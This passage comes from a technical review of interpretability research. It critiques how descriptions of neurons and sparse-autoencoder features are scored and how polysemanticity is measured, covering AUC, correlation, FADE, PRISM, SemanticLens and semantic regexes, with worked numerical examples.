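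Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried replacing a concept with its largest subcategory or its smallest broader category in WordNet. The same five scores passed. Reversed AUC still failed, though it fell for more neurons with a broader WordNet category (52%) than with random extra labels (17%), perhaps because the broader categories often contain far more than twice as many images.

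Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, and cosine similarity passes them despite a serious flaw. Adding 1 to every activation of a neuron doesn't change what it responds to, and the next layer can easily compensate. But when Oikarinen and colleagues made this change to a set of neurons with known concepts, cosine similarity went from one of the best scores at identifying the correct concepts to almost useless, while the other scores didn't change. They recommend correlation instead, which was also the best of 17 scores at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Most of the neurons in that comparison were output neurons, whose function is known, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

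### Why rare concepts are a problem

The scores that fail do so mostly because the concept is rare. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on ten images out of 10,000 and 0 on the rest. The too-narrow description below matches five of those ten images, and the too-broad one matches all ten plus ten others.

| Score | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
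| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Reversed AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The narrow description keeps a high AUC for the same reason that Bykov and colleagues' search favoured single classes. The five images it misses are very few compared with the 9,990 that don't activate the neuron. If the neuron were active on half of all images, a description that missed half of those would have an AUC of 0.83, and the fault would be easy to see. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely, so this problem is especially serious for them.

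Now suppose the ten images are five cats and five cars. The description "cat" is then too narrow. Adding "OR car" raises the correlation from 0.71 to 1, so a method with a tolerance of 0.02 would add it. The addition raises AUC by less than 0.0003 and mean activation difference by 0.0005, and it doesn't change precision. A method that used any of these three scores to decide when to stop would return "cat", and the neuron would look monosemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise classify a description that names only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron as too specific.

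Choosing descriptions by a score that doesn't penalize excess breadth can also produce short ones. The word "photograph" has perfect recall for every neuron in an image network. Choosing by recall can also produce very long descriptions, because adding another concept with OR never lowers recall.

Top-and-random sampling makes it hard to detect that a description is too broad, even when the score is correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random. If a description wrongly covers 0.1% of all inputs, the 25 random ones have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. The top-and-random scores in OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL therefore do little to distinguish a precise description from a vague one. Researchers can still oversample strong activations to save money if they give the random inputs more weight to compensate.

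Evaluations that generate new inputs have the opposite bias. An image generator makes pictures of the description, and researchers compare the neuron's activations on these and on ordinary images. Some ordinary images also match the description but are counted as non-matches, so many labels are missing. This is why such evaluations use AUC or mean activation difference, which missing labels hardly affect, and why they can't detect when a description is too narrow. PRISM, which writes several descriptions per neuron, is also scored with AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining the two into F1.

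Newer papers still use a mixture of scores. Liu and Miao use correlation on held-out text. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists accuracy, AUC and IoU as widely used measures, and derives limits on how much such scores can change on new data. These limits help against overfitting, but a description that is too narrow will also have a high AUC on new data. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports a score called mean Activation Rate, so its results are hard to compare with the others. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tests for completeness by giving a language model a sentence that strongly activates one component and asking it to pick that component's description out of five. The other four descriptions belong to unrelated components. A description that leaves out a meaning should fail on sentences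 with that meaning, but a vague description can easily pass because it only has to fit better than four unrelated ones.

### Using several scores to find the fault

A single number, even a reliable one, doesn't show what is wrong with a description. In the table of rare concepts, the too-narrow and too-broad descriptions have the same IoU and the same correlation. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore give each description of a language-model neuron or feature four scores:

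- Clarity: a language model writes new texts based on the description. The score is high if these activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates how clearly existing texts express the description, and Puri and colleagues discard the partial matches. The score is high if the texts that clearly match activate the feature more than those that don't match.
- Purity: this uses the same ratings, but falls when texts that don't match the description are among the strongest activations. It is the average precision, with the texts ranked by activation.
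- Faithfulness: Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by different factors while the model is writing. The score is high if one of these factors makes the model write much more about the described concept than it does with the feature switched off.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, so, like AUC, they can be high for a description that names only one of a feature's several meanings. Purity is the score that reveals the omission, because texts with the other meanings activate the feature strongly without matching the description.

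The paper's examples show how the scores work together. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity is low because texts about ordinary belts don't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are high, presumably because most of the sampled texts that mentioned a belt used the idiom. Another description names the main meaning of a polysemantic feature, and only its purity is low. A third is far too broad, which lowers both responsiveness and purity because many of the texts that match it don't activate the feature.

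Puri and colleagues also compared these scores with an existing simulation score for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and their purity was lower. Evidently, a description can get a high simulation score even if it leaves out some of a neuron's meanings. This may be due to how the texts were sampled rather than to the correlation itself, since correlation passes both sanity tests.

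Faithfulness concerns what a feature does to the output instead of what activates it. For Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, average faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for sparse autoencoder features, even though the descriptions of both did fairly well on the other three scores. An accurate description of what activates a neuron may therefore give very little information about its effect on the output. The average for neurons may also be low because the measure doesn't capture neurons that suppress a concept.

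### Does any of these scores penalise length?

None of the scores in this section has a term for length. The 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested depend only on the neuron's activations and on which inputs match the description. "Pet" and "dog OR cat" match the same three images in the six-image example, so they get the same result on each of the 18 scores. A hundred-word description that matched the same images would get that result too.

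The scores that pass the sanity tests do penalise excess breadth, which is easy to confuse with length. The one-word description "animal" loses half its IoU for being too broad, while "dog OR cat OR hamster OR rabbit" is four times as long and loses nothing if the images contain no hamsters or rabbits.

The same is true of FADE. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a feature to respond to several unrelated topics, as long as its description covers all of them. A polysemantic feature can get a purity of 1 if its description lists all its meanings, so high purity doesn't show that a feature has one meaning. Low purity does show that something is missing from the description.

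Length can still lower a score indirectly. A simulator may misread a long, complicated description, and concepts that fit chance patterns in the probing dataset will lower the score on new inputs. Neither effect is strong enough to keep descriptions short, so researchers have to set a maximum length or a tolerance. The choice of score then determines whether the method stops because the description is complete or because the score doesn't reflect what is missing.

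## How can one tell whether several concepts amount to one meaning?

The descriptions "ski, sled, snowmobile" and "ski, lemur, teacup" both have a length of three. Even if both fit their neurons perfectly, the first neuron seems to have one meaning (travel over snow) and the second three. Length can also rank neurons wrongly by polysemanticity. "Ski, teacup" is shorter than "ski, sled, snowmobile", but it describes a more polysemantic neuron.

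These descriptions differ in the spread of their concepts, or how far apart the concepts are in meaning. Researchers usually measure spread with an embedding model, a network that turns texts or images into vectors. Inputs with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors, calculated like a correlation but without subtracting the averages, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In an invented example, the three pairs in "ski, sled, snowmobile" might have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.8, while the pairs in "ski, lemur, teacup" might average 0.2.

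### Five descriptions for every neuron

PRISM, the method introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), measures spread in language models:

1. Run the model on excerpts of web text, each 512 tokens long, and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts from across the top 1% of these averages.
2. Turn the excerpts into vectors with an embedding model and divide them into five clusters with k-means.
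3. Give a language model the 20 most activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked. It writes one short description per cluster.
4. Turn the five descriptions into vectors and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs.

Linear explanations let the number of concepts vary but do not measure how much the concepts differ. PRISM gives each neuron five descriptions and measures how much they differ. If a neuron has only one meaning, its five descriptions should be nearly the same. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, almost all of the descriptions mentioned units of time.

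The paper calls the average similarity the "polysemanticity score", which is confusing because a high value means that the neuron is *monosemantic*. The definition and the worked examples use this direction, but one sentence about the experiments reverses it. The name "average similarity" is less likely to be misread.

An average over pairs loses some information. Suppose that two descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9 and two descriptions of different meanings have a similarity of 0.3:

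| The five descriptions | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All have the same meaning | 0.90 |
| Four share a meaning, one differs | 0.66 |
| Three share one meaning, two share another | 0.54 |
| Two share a meaning, the others all differ | 0.36 |
| All differ | 0.30 |

A neuron with an average of 0.54 might have two distinct meanings or five loosely related ones. Each cluster also has the same weight in the average, whether it contains 20 excerpts or 600.

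A rare meaning may not get its own cluster. K-means is designed to minimise the squared distances between excerpts and the centre of their cluster. If 20 of the 1,000 excerpts show a second meaning, separating them may reduce these distances less than splitting the other 980 in half. This happens when the centre of each half is more than about a seventh as far from the centre of the 980 as the centre of the 20 is. With five clusters, k-means could split the main meaning several times and leave the rare one mixed in.

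### The best of five descriptions

To check the descriptions, the PRISM researchers had a language model write ten texts from each one. They then used AUC to compare the neuron's activations on these texts and on 1,000 ordinary ones. They did this for 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL, and repeated it with two kinds of deliberately bad description:

| Source of the descriptions | AUC, best of five | AUC, average of five |
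|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, reassigned at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, written from clusters of unrelated sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |

OpenAI's 2023 method, which gives each neuron one description, has an AUC of 0.64. PRISM's higher AUC of 0.85 is for the best of five descriptions, which the researchers selected using that same AUC. The best of five descriptions of *other* neurons reaches 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single description.

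Compared with that control, the remaining gain is 0.20. So PRISM often finds at least one description that fits well, but a typical one scores 0.65, no better than OpenAI's. One could test whether the gain comes from looking for several meanings by having OpenAI's method write five descriptions per neuron and taking the best.

The average AUC of the five descriptions is also more relevant to polysemanticity than the best description's AUC. If a neuron has all five meanings, texts about any of them should activate it. When the best description has an AUC of 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average only 0.60, compared with 0.49 when descriptions are randomly reassigned. Many of the descriptions that go into the average similarity therefore fit the neuron poorly. AUC also doesn't penalise splitting one meaning into five narrow ones, since it fails the sanity test for descriptions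 that are too narrow.

Inaccurate descriptions can make a neuron look polysemantic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity between a neuron's descriptions was often close to that of randomly assigned descriptions. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond to more diverse things. But the descriptions' average AUC was 0.52, about chance, and five wrong descriptions would be just as dissimilar.

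The opposite happened with Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2. Its features had the highest average similarity of any tested, but an average AUC of only 0.43. The similarity makes them look the most monosemantic, while the low AUC suggests that the five descriptions agreed with each other without fitting the feature. The true AUC may be somewhat higher, because the paper's formula counts ties as 0 instead of one half, and sparse features often have zero activation on both texts. Either way, the spread of the descriptions, like their length, is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate they are.

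There is little evidence yet on whether people's judgments match the average similarity. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, one co-author looked at the clusters for six features, without seeing PRISM's descriptions, and rated how polysemantic each feature was. The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and the computed similarity but doesn't give the number. The co-author saw only the clusters that PRISM had made, so the ratings can't show whether the clustering missed meanings or split one meaning into several clusters.

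Such divisions are a risk because PRISM clusters whole excerpts. A neuron that responds to the word "a" will be active in excerpts about cooking, football and tax law. The clusters may then reflect the subjects of the excerpts instead of different things the neuron responds to. One of PRISM's main examples is a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles ("a" and "an"). These could be three meanings or one grammatical pattern in different kinds of text.

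### Comparing the images directly

For image networks, one can skip the descriptions and measure the spread of the images themselves. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that activate a neuron most and crop them to the part that is relevant to the neuron. They turn the crops into vectors with an image model, usually DINOv2, and split the vectors into two clusters, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The neuron's polysemanticity is then

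$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{v \in V_1} v,\ \sum_{v \in V_2} v\Big)$$

Here a high score does mean that the neuron is polysemantic.

They also measure clarity, which is the average similarity over all pairs of images. Clarity alone can't distinguish a neuron with one loose theme from a neuron with two tight ones. Here is an invented example with 20 images, split into two clusters of ten, in which every vector has a length of 1:

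| | One loose theme | Two tight themes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of images in the same cluster | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of images in different clusters | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Clarity | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Polysemanticity | 0.19 | 0.95 |

Adding the vectors in a cluster cancels out much of what is particular to each image and leaves the theme. The two clusters' sums therefore point in similar directions if the clusters share one loose theme, and in almost unrelated directions if each has its own tight theme.

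Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the size of each cluster hardly affects the score. If the second theme had only two of the 20 images, the score would be 0.96. The measure is therefore sensitive to rare meanings, but two stray images could have the same effect. It also always uses two clusters, so a neuron with three unrelated meanings gets about the same score as a neuron with two.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the measure against the judgements of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the 20 image crops that most activated a neuron and said whether the crops had one theme, two, three or more, or none. "One" counted as monosemantic, "two" and "three or more" as polysemantic, and "none" as halfway between. Dreyer and colleagues report correlations above 0.74 between their computed measures and human judgements. The two-cluster measure generally matched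 people's answers better than clarity did.

This is much better evidence than PRISM's six features, though the way Dreyer and colleagues filtered participants may make their clarity measure look slightly better than it is. Each participant also judged control grids, which showed images from one very clear neuron or a mixture from two. They dropped participants who got fewer than 72% of these right, which left 85 of 108. They had used their clarity measure to select the clear neurons, so the filter favours people whose judgements agree with that measure.

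Spread and length give opposite results for vision transformers. Linear explanations are much shorter for ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50, so the transformer looks more monosemantic by length. But Dreyer and colleagues found that vision transformers tend to have less clear and more polysemantic neurons than ResNets. They point out that many transformer units lack the step that replaces negative sums with zero, so they can combine several signals more easily.

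Some of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. The two papers may not have measured the same units within the transformers. Many of the short descriptions belong to neurons that the concepts barely capture, and the images that activate such neurons could still vary widely. Dreyer and colleagues couldn't use their usual cropping method on transformers, and a rougher crop leaves in more background, which makes the images look less alike.

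Because the image measure needs no descriptions, researchers can also use it to compare ways of training a network. When Dreyer and colleagues added a penalty on activations during training, average polysemanticity fell from 91.5% to 67.0% in ResNet-34 but stayed at about 83% in VGG-13.

### Could the clusters be chance?

K-means returns as many clusters as it is asked for, even from data with no groups in it. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, therefore compare each channel with random versions of its own data. They take the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, turn them into vectors with CLIP, and choose whichever number of clusters from two to five separates best. Then they compute three scores:

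- $S$, how well separated the clusters are (the silhouette coefficient, which compares distances within clusters and between them).
- $Q$, how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- $D$, how clearly each cluster matches one name. For each cluster, this is the similarity to the best-matching text minus the similarity to the second best, and $D$ is the average over clusters.

For each score, they subtract the mean of 20 random versions and divide by the standard deviation of those versions. A logistic function then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three values, so one low value is enough to make it low. A channel at chance on all three scores gets $0.5^3 = 0.125$, and a channel two standard deviations above chance on all three gets about 0.68.

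Gupta and Kumar report that the index separates the real channels in layer4 of ResNet-50 from random data with an AUC of 0.987. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.599, apparently a misprint.) They also report higher values in layer4 than in layer3, which agrees with the lengths of linear explanations. But $Q$ and $D$ are higher for clusters that match ImageNet-style classes and have familiar names. As with length, layer4 may score higher because the available concepts suit it better.

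Gupta and Kumar say they made the random versions for $S$ by rotating all of a channel's vectors together. Rotation doesn't change the distance between any two vectors, so the clusters should be exactly as well separated as before, and $S$ should always come out at chance. They note that rotations preserve distances, but later say that these rotations destroy the geometric structure. They report an AUC of 1.000 for $S$ on its own, which is hard to explain if they made the random versions as described.

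The other two scores have a different weakness, which is that both may be high when the clusters share one meaning. A neuron that responds to dogs could have one cluster of spaniels and another of huskies. These clusters match the class labels, so $Q$ is high. $D$ may be high too, because it measures how well a name fits each cluster, not how much the clusters differ. Two clusters that both clearly matched "dog" would get a high $D$. This doesn't always happen, since the index gave a fairly low value to a channel that responds to dog faces.

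Gupta and Kumar also edited images to test whether the clusters affect the neuron's activation. For ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the most activating patch in an image with another patch from the same cluster, and the activation rose by 0.15 on average. Using a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered the activation. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. The result is strange for a polysemantic neuron, though, because both clusters come from the 50 patches that activate the neuron most. The neuron's activation may also depend on the surrounding image, which would match a patch from the same cluster better.

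### Using the neuron's own weights

All these measures rely on an outside model to say which inputs are similar. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) uses the neuron itself. Foote's "neuron embedding" is the list of products of inputs and weights that the neuron adds up:

$$e = (h_1 w_1,\ h_2 w_2,\ \dots,\ h_d w_d)$$

where $h$ is the input vector and $w$ the neuron's weights. Two inputs are similar if they activate the neuron through the same products. Here is an invented neuron with weights of (1, 1, 0, 0):

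| Input | Input vector | Products | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0, 4) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| B | (0, 3, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| C | (3, 0, 4, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The input vector of A is more similar to that of B (0.64) than to that of C (0.36). But A and B are similar only because of the fourth number, which the neuron ignores. If we compare the products instead, the similarity is 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C. At least in this example, comparing the products solves the problem of the neuron that responds to "a" in texts on different subjects.

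Foote applied the method to GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 text examples that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. He merged the examples into clusters step by step, stopping at a distance of 0.5 (one minus the cosine similarity). This lets the number of clusters vary and also gives a measure of spread. One neuron had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another had a common behaviour with almost 50 times as many examples as its rare one, so someone who read only a few examples would have called the neuron monosemantic.

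Clusters of the products were tighter than clusters of the input vectors (a typical distance within clusters of 0.21 instead of 0.31) and further apart (0.73 instead of 0.63). This doesn't prove that the clusters are correct, and Foote's evidence that they contain fewer mistakes is anecdotal.

The method doesn't need an outside model, but its result depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its inputs. Rotating the first two coordinates in the table by 45 degrees, in both the weights and the inputs, leaves all three activations at 3. But the products become (3, 0, 0, 0) for every input, and the similarity of A and B rises from 0 to 1. The method then finds one cluster instead of two, even though the neuron does the same thing as before.

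Foote also added a penalty for spread when training a sparse autoencoder on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The average distance between the inputs that activate a feature fell from 0.21 to 0.08, even though the typical feature became active on 32 test images instead of 7. He suggests that the features became broader but more unified. However, replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's version lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 1.5 without it.

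### Removing descriptions that repeat each other

Similarity can also help decide how many descriptions to keep. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that captions a neuron's most activating images and has a language model summarise the captions as five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes pictures of each candidate, and the method ranks the candidates by how strongly their pictures activate the neuron. The standard version keeps one description. Another version keeps several of the top candidates, but if their CLIP similarity is above 0.81, it keeps only the best one.

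With a rule like this, the number of descriptions begins to reflect the number of meanings. "Ski" and "skiing" would count as one meaning, and "ski" and "teacup" as two. The threshold of 0.81 seems reasonable for CLIP, because when Bai and colleagues described the same neurons with two different captioning models, the two sets of descriptions had an average similarity of 0.87.

Dissimilar descriptions can describe a single meaning. One neuron in ResNet-50 got labels for interiors and for things that are mostly black and white. It is polysemantic if it responds to any interior and also to anything black and white, but it has one meaning if it responds only to black-and-white interiors. The similarity of the labels can't distinguish these cases, because it is the same in both. A logical formula would distinguish them by joining the labels with OR in the first case and AND in the second. One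 could test which case holds by showing the neuron a colourful interior and a black-and-white landscape.

Unlike PRISM, NeuronScope has a step for correcting a description that fits its neuron badly. It goes back to the neuron's activations and revises the description of each meaning. This should help with inaccurate descriptions that make a neuron look polysemantic. But the higher correlations that Liu and Miao report show only that the descriptions fit better as a set, not that they refer to separate meanings, since splitting "bird" into species can also raise the correlation.

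### When one meaning looks like several

All of these methods except Foote's measure similarity with an embedding model and assume that the same measure applies to the neuron. Different embedding models can give quite different results. When Gupta and Kumar computed $D$ for 200 neurons with two text encoders, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.21. Their index also depends on how many patches they use. The rankings of neurons with 40 and 50 patches have a correlation of only about 0.42.

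Bai and colleagues' results show how much the scale can change. They compared descriptions of 26 output neurons with the names of the classes those neurons detect, using CLIP and another embedding model, mpnet. They did this for three versions of their method, each with a different language model:

| Language model that wrote the descriptions | Similarity, CLIP | Similarity, mpnet |
|---|---|---|
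| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

The same descriptions get 0.64 from CLIP and 0.14 from mpnet, so a threshold of 0.81 would mean something very different for mpnet. One can partly correct for this by measuring the similarity each embedding model gives to unrelated descriptions and to two descriptions of the same thing, and placing other scores between these two values. Some disagreement would remain, since CLIP ranks GPT-4 Turbo first and mpnet ranks LLaMA2 first.

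Even a perfect measure of similarity between words would fail for some neurons. It would classify the vertical-rails unit as polysemantic, because the words "cradle", "autobus" and "fire escape" have little in common. Bai and colleagues found a similar neuron, which seems to respond to patterns of lines. Their method missed the pattern because the lines were part of other things, such as natural scenery, and the captions described those instead.

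Comparing image crops should work better for such neurons. Crops of a cradle and a fire escape may look alike if both show mainly rails, but the embedding model still has to weight the rails more heavily than the objects. Dreyer and colleagues note that clarity is low for very abstract concepts, whose images seem unrelated at first glance.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a network that distinguishes the two animals may use them very differently. A neuron that responds to both would seem monosemantic when measured with an embedding model, although the rest of the network might use them as two separate signals.

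The units that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand would make a good test of these measures, especially the 40 that were polysemantic and the 28 whose concepts looked alike but had unrelated names. A text-based measure would probably give both groups a large spread. If an image-based measure gave the 28 units a clearly smaller spread than the 40, it would detect a difference that neither the length nor the words of the descriptions can show.

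## Do longer descriptions of language-model features mean more complex features?

A feature in a language model might activate on politicians' last names, but only right after a title, as in "Senator Warren". Its description needs several parts (a title, a name and their order), but the feature has one meaning. A feature described as "dogs or invoices" has a shorter description but two unrelated meanings. It is less complex than the first feature and more polysemantic. Complexity and polysemanticity can each make a description longer, so length alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

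It isn't clear how many parts a free-text description has. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a notation that makes the parts explicit and used it to compare features across a model's layers.

### A notation for features

The name comes from regular expressions, or regexes, which programmers use to search text for patterns. A semantic regex can also match by meaning. It has three kinds of basic unit, or primitive:

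- A *symbol* matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A *lexeme* matches a word in any grammatical form. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A *field* matches by meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Four modifiers combine or restrict the primitives:

- *Context* limits a match to one topic. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches the colour in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".
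- *Sequence* puts one unit directly after another.
- *Alternation*, with the sign `|`, matches either of two units.
- *Optionality*, with the sign `?`, allows a unit to be missing. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

To translate "the last name of a politician when it follows their title", start with the title. Many different words are political titles, so this part is a field, and so is the last name. A sequence then puts them in order:

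`[:field political title:][:field last name:]`

The translation has no separate part for "politician" because the title already implies it.

Boggust and colleagues looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, and added to the notation until it could describe all of them. The number of components still depends on judgement. For example, their prompt counts `[:field human rights legislation:]` as a single component, although it combines at least two ideas.

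### Writing and scoring the descriptions

The features came from sparse autoencoders for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. There was one set of features for GPT-2 and two for Gemma, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. Boggust and colleagues chose these over neurons because they often have only one meaning. They described each feature as follows:

1. Take the ten excerpts that activate the feature most, each up to 32 tokens long. Highlight every token with more than 30% of the feature's maximum activation.
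2. Give the excerpts to GPT-4o-mini with a definition of the notation and four worked examples. The model writes a short explanation and then a semantic regex.
3. Use GPT-4o-mini again, in separate calls, to score the semantic regex.

They used the four FADE scores (clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness), plus detection and fuzzing. In detection, the model gets 50 excerpts that activate the feature and 50 random ones, and judges which match the description. Fuzzing is similar, but the model judges only the highlighted tokens.

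For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also wrote prose descriptions using two existing prompts. The first, from OpenAI's 2023 study, lists every token in five excerpts with its activation, and the model completes a sentence about what the neuron detects. The second shows 20 excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted, and the model describes what they have in common.

### How much of the length comes from the prompt?

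These are the lengths in characters for 100 random features per layer in each of the three sets:

| Prompt | Median length | Middle half of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 | 19–59 |
| Prose, OpenAI's prompt | 55 | 46–66 |
| Prose, highlighting prompt | 139 | 119–166 |

When the same model describes the same features, the median prose description is about 2.5 times as long with the highlighting prompt as with OpenAI's prompt. This difference is much larger than the difference between features. At least three quarters of the descriptions from OpenAI's prompt have 66 characters or fewer, and at least three quarters from the highlighting prompt have 119 or more. A difference in prose length between two papers could therefore easily come from their prompts.

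The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. OpenAI's prompt supplies the start of the sentence, and its worked examples have answers as short as "phrases related to community". The highlighting prompt includes instructions to cover the possible patterns thoroughly, but also to be brief. The number and length of the excerpts also differ between the two set-ups, so the wording may not be the only cause.

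The semantic regexes are short partly because the prompt asks for the fewest components that describe the pattern precisely. The symbol notation adds 11 characters to the string it matches, so `[:symbol 54:]` has 13 characters. The highlighting prompt produced 111 characters for the same feature, including a remark that the number often goes with events. But a terse description in plain English can be shorter than the notation. "Politician's last name after a title" has 36 characters, and its translation into a semantic regex above has 44.

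Semantic regexes vary much more in length from feature to feature than prose descriptions do. Their upper quartile is about three times the lower one, compared with 1.4 times for either kind of prose. At least a quarter of the semantic regexes have 19 characters or fewer, which is only enough for one primitive. GPT-4o-mini seems to write prose of a fairly standard length whatever the feature, so the length of a semantic regex is more likely to reflect something about the feature.

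### Are the shorter descriptions as accurate?

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose. These are the average scores for the GPT-2 features:

| Score | Prose, OpenAI's prompt | Prose, highlighting prompt | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
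| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Semantic regexes score higher than OpenAI's prompt on four of the six measures but lower than the highlighting prompt on all six. The claim of equal accuracy relies on non-inferiority tests, which a new method can pass even if it is slightly worse than the old one, as long as the difference is within a chosen margin, here 5%.

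Boggust and colleagues report non-inferiority in five of the 18 combinations of score and feature set: clarity in all three feature sets, detection in GPT-2, and responsiveness in the larger Gemma set. The rounded averages for detection in GPT-2 differ by 0.05, so that result must be close to the margin.

The gap is largest for purity. In the two Gemma sets, semantic regexes have a purity of 0.58 and 0.59, against 0.77 and 0.75 for the highlighting prompt. Boggust and colleagues' online results viewer has somewhat different averages for GPT-2, but semantic regexes have the lowest purity of the three methods there too. Low purity suggests that the semantic regexes leave out some of what activates the features, which is a risk when a prompt shows only the top ten excerpts and asks for as few components as possible.

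Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini, which is given only a short definition of the notation, makes mistakes when it applies a semantic regex. If so, a stronger model should close the gap. But when Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o for both writing and scoring, on 520 GPT-2 features, the gap barely changed, with purity rising from 0.68 to 0.74 for semantic regexes and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the highlighting prompt.

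With GPT-4o, OpenAI's prompt reached a purity of 0.84, nearly as high as the highlighting prompt's. The paper doesn't give the lengths of GPT-4o's descriptions, but if they were still short, then short descriptions can have high purity.

### Do the extra words help people?

To see how well people understood the descriptions, Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their organisation. Each expert saw three semantic regexes and three prose descriptions from the highlighting prompt, all for different features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss.

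The experts did better with semantic regexes on nine of the 12 features. This is suggestive, but if the two formats were equally good, one of them would still come out ahead on at least nine features about 15% of the time. The researchers also chose only features that had accurate descriptions in both formats, and they didn't test the shorter prose from OpenAI's prompt.

An extra detail in a description can mislead people about what activates a feature. One feature activates on forms of "expected to", but its prose description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore tried to write a near miss, a sentence that would almost activate the feature, about someone who didn't know the meaning of the phrase "expected to". The sentence activated the feature strongly because the feature doesn't depend on anticipation. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol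 to:]`, doesn't mention anticipation, and every participant who saw it wrote phrases that worked.

For another feature, the extra words were useful. It activates on days of the week within full sentences, but its semantic regex was only `[:field days of the week:]`. Many participants wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The prose description mentioned specific events, which prompted participants to write longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

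### Longer descriptions in later layers

To analyze complexity, Boggust and colleagues generated semantic regexes for 1,000 features per layer in each of the three sets. The average number of components (symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts) rises steadily from early to late layers. In later layers, fewer of the descriptions are single primitives and more are sequences or alternations. The components also become more abstract, with fewer lexemes and more fields. In conference slides from 2026, Boggust and colleagues give `[:lexeme run:]` as an example of a simple feature and `[:symbol born:][:field location:][:field date:]` as an example of a complex one.

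They interpret the trend as increasing complexity, which agrees with earlier research on what later layers represent. But the number of components could also rise because features in later layers have more meanings. Here are four descriptions in words, the last of them invented:

| Description | Components | Meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Any form of "run" | 1 | 1 |
| "Born", then a place, then a date | 3 | 1 |
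| "Left" or "right", in texts about political affiliation | 3 | 1 |
| Dogs or invoices | 2 | 2 |

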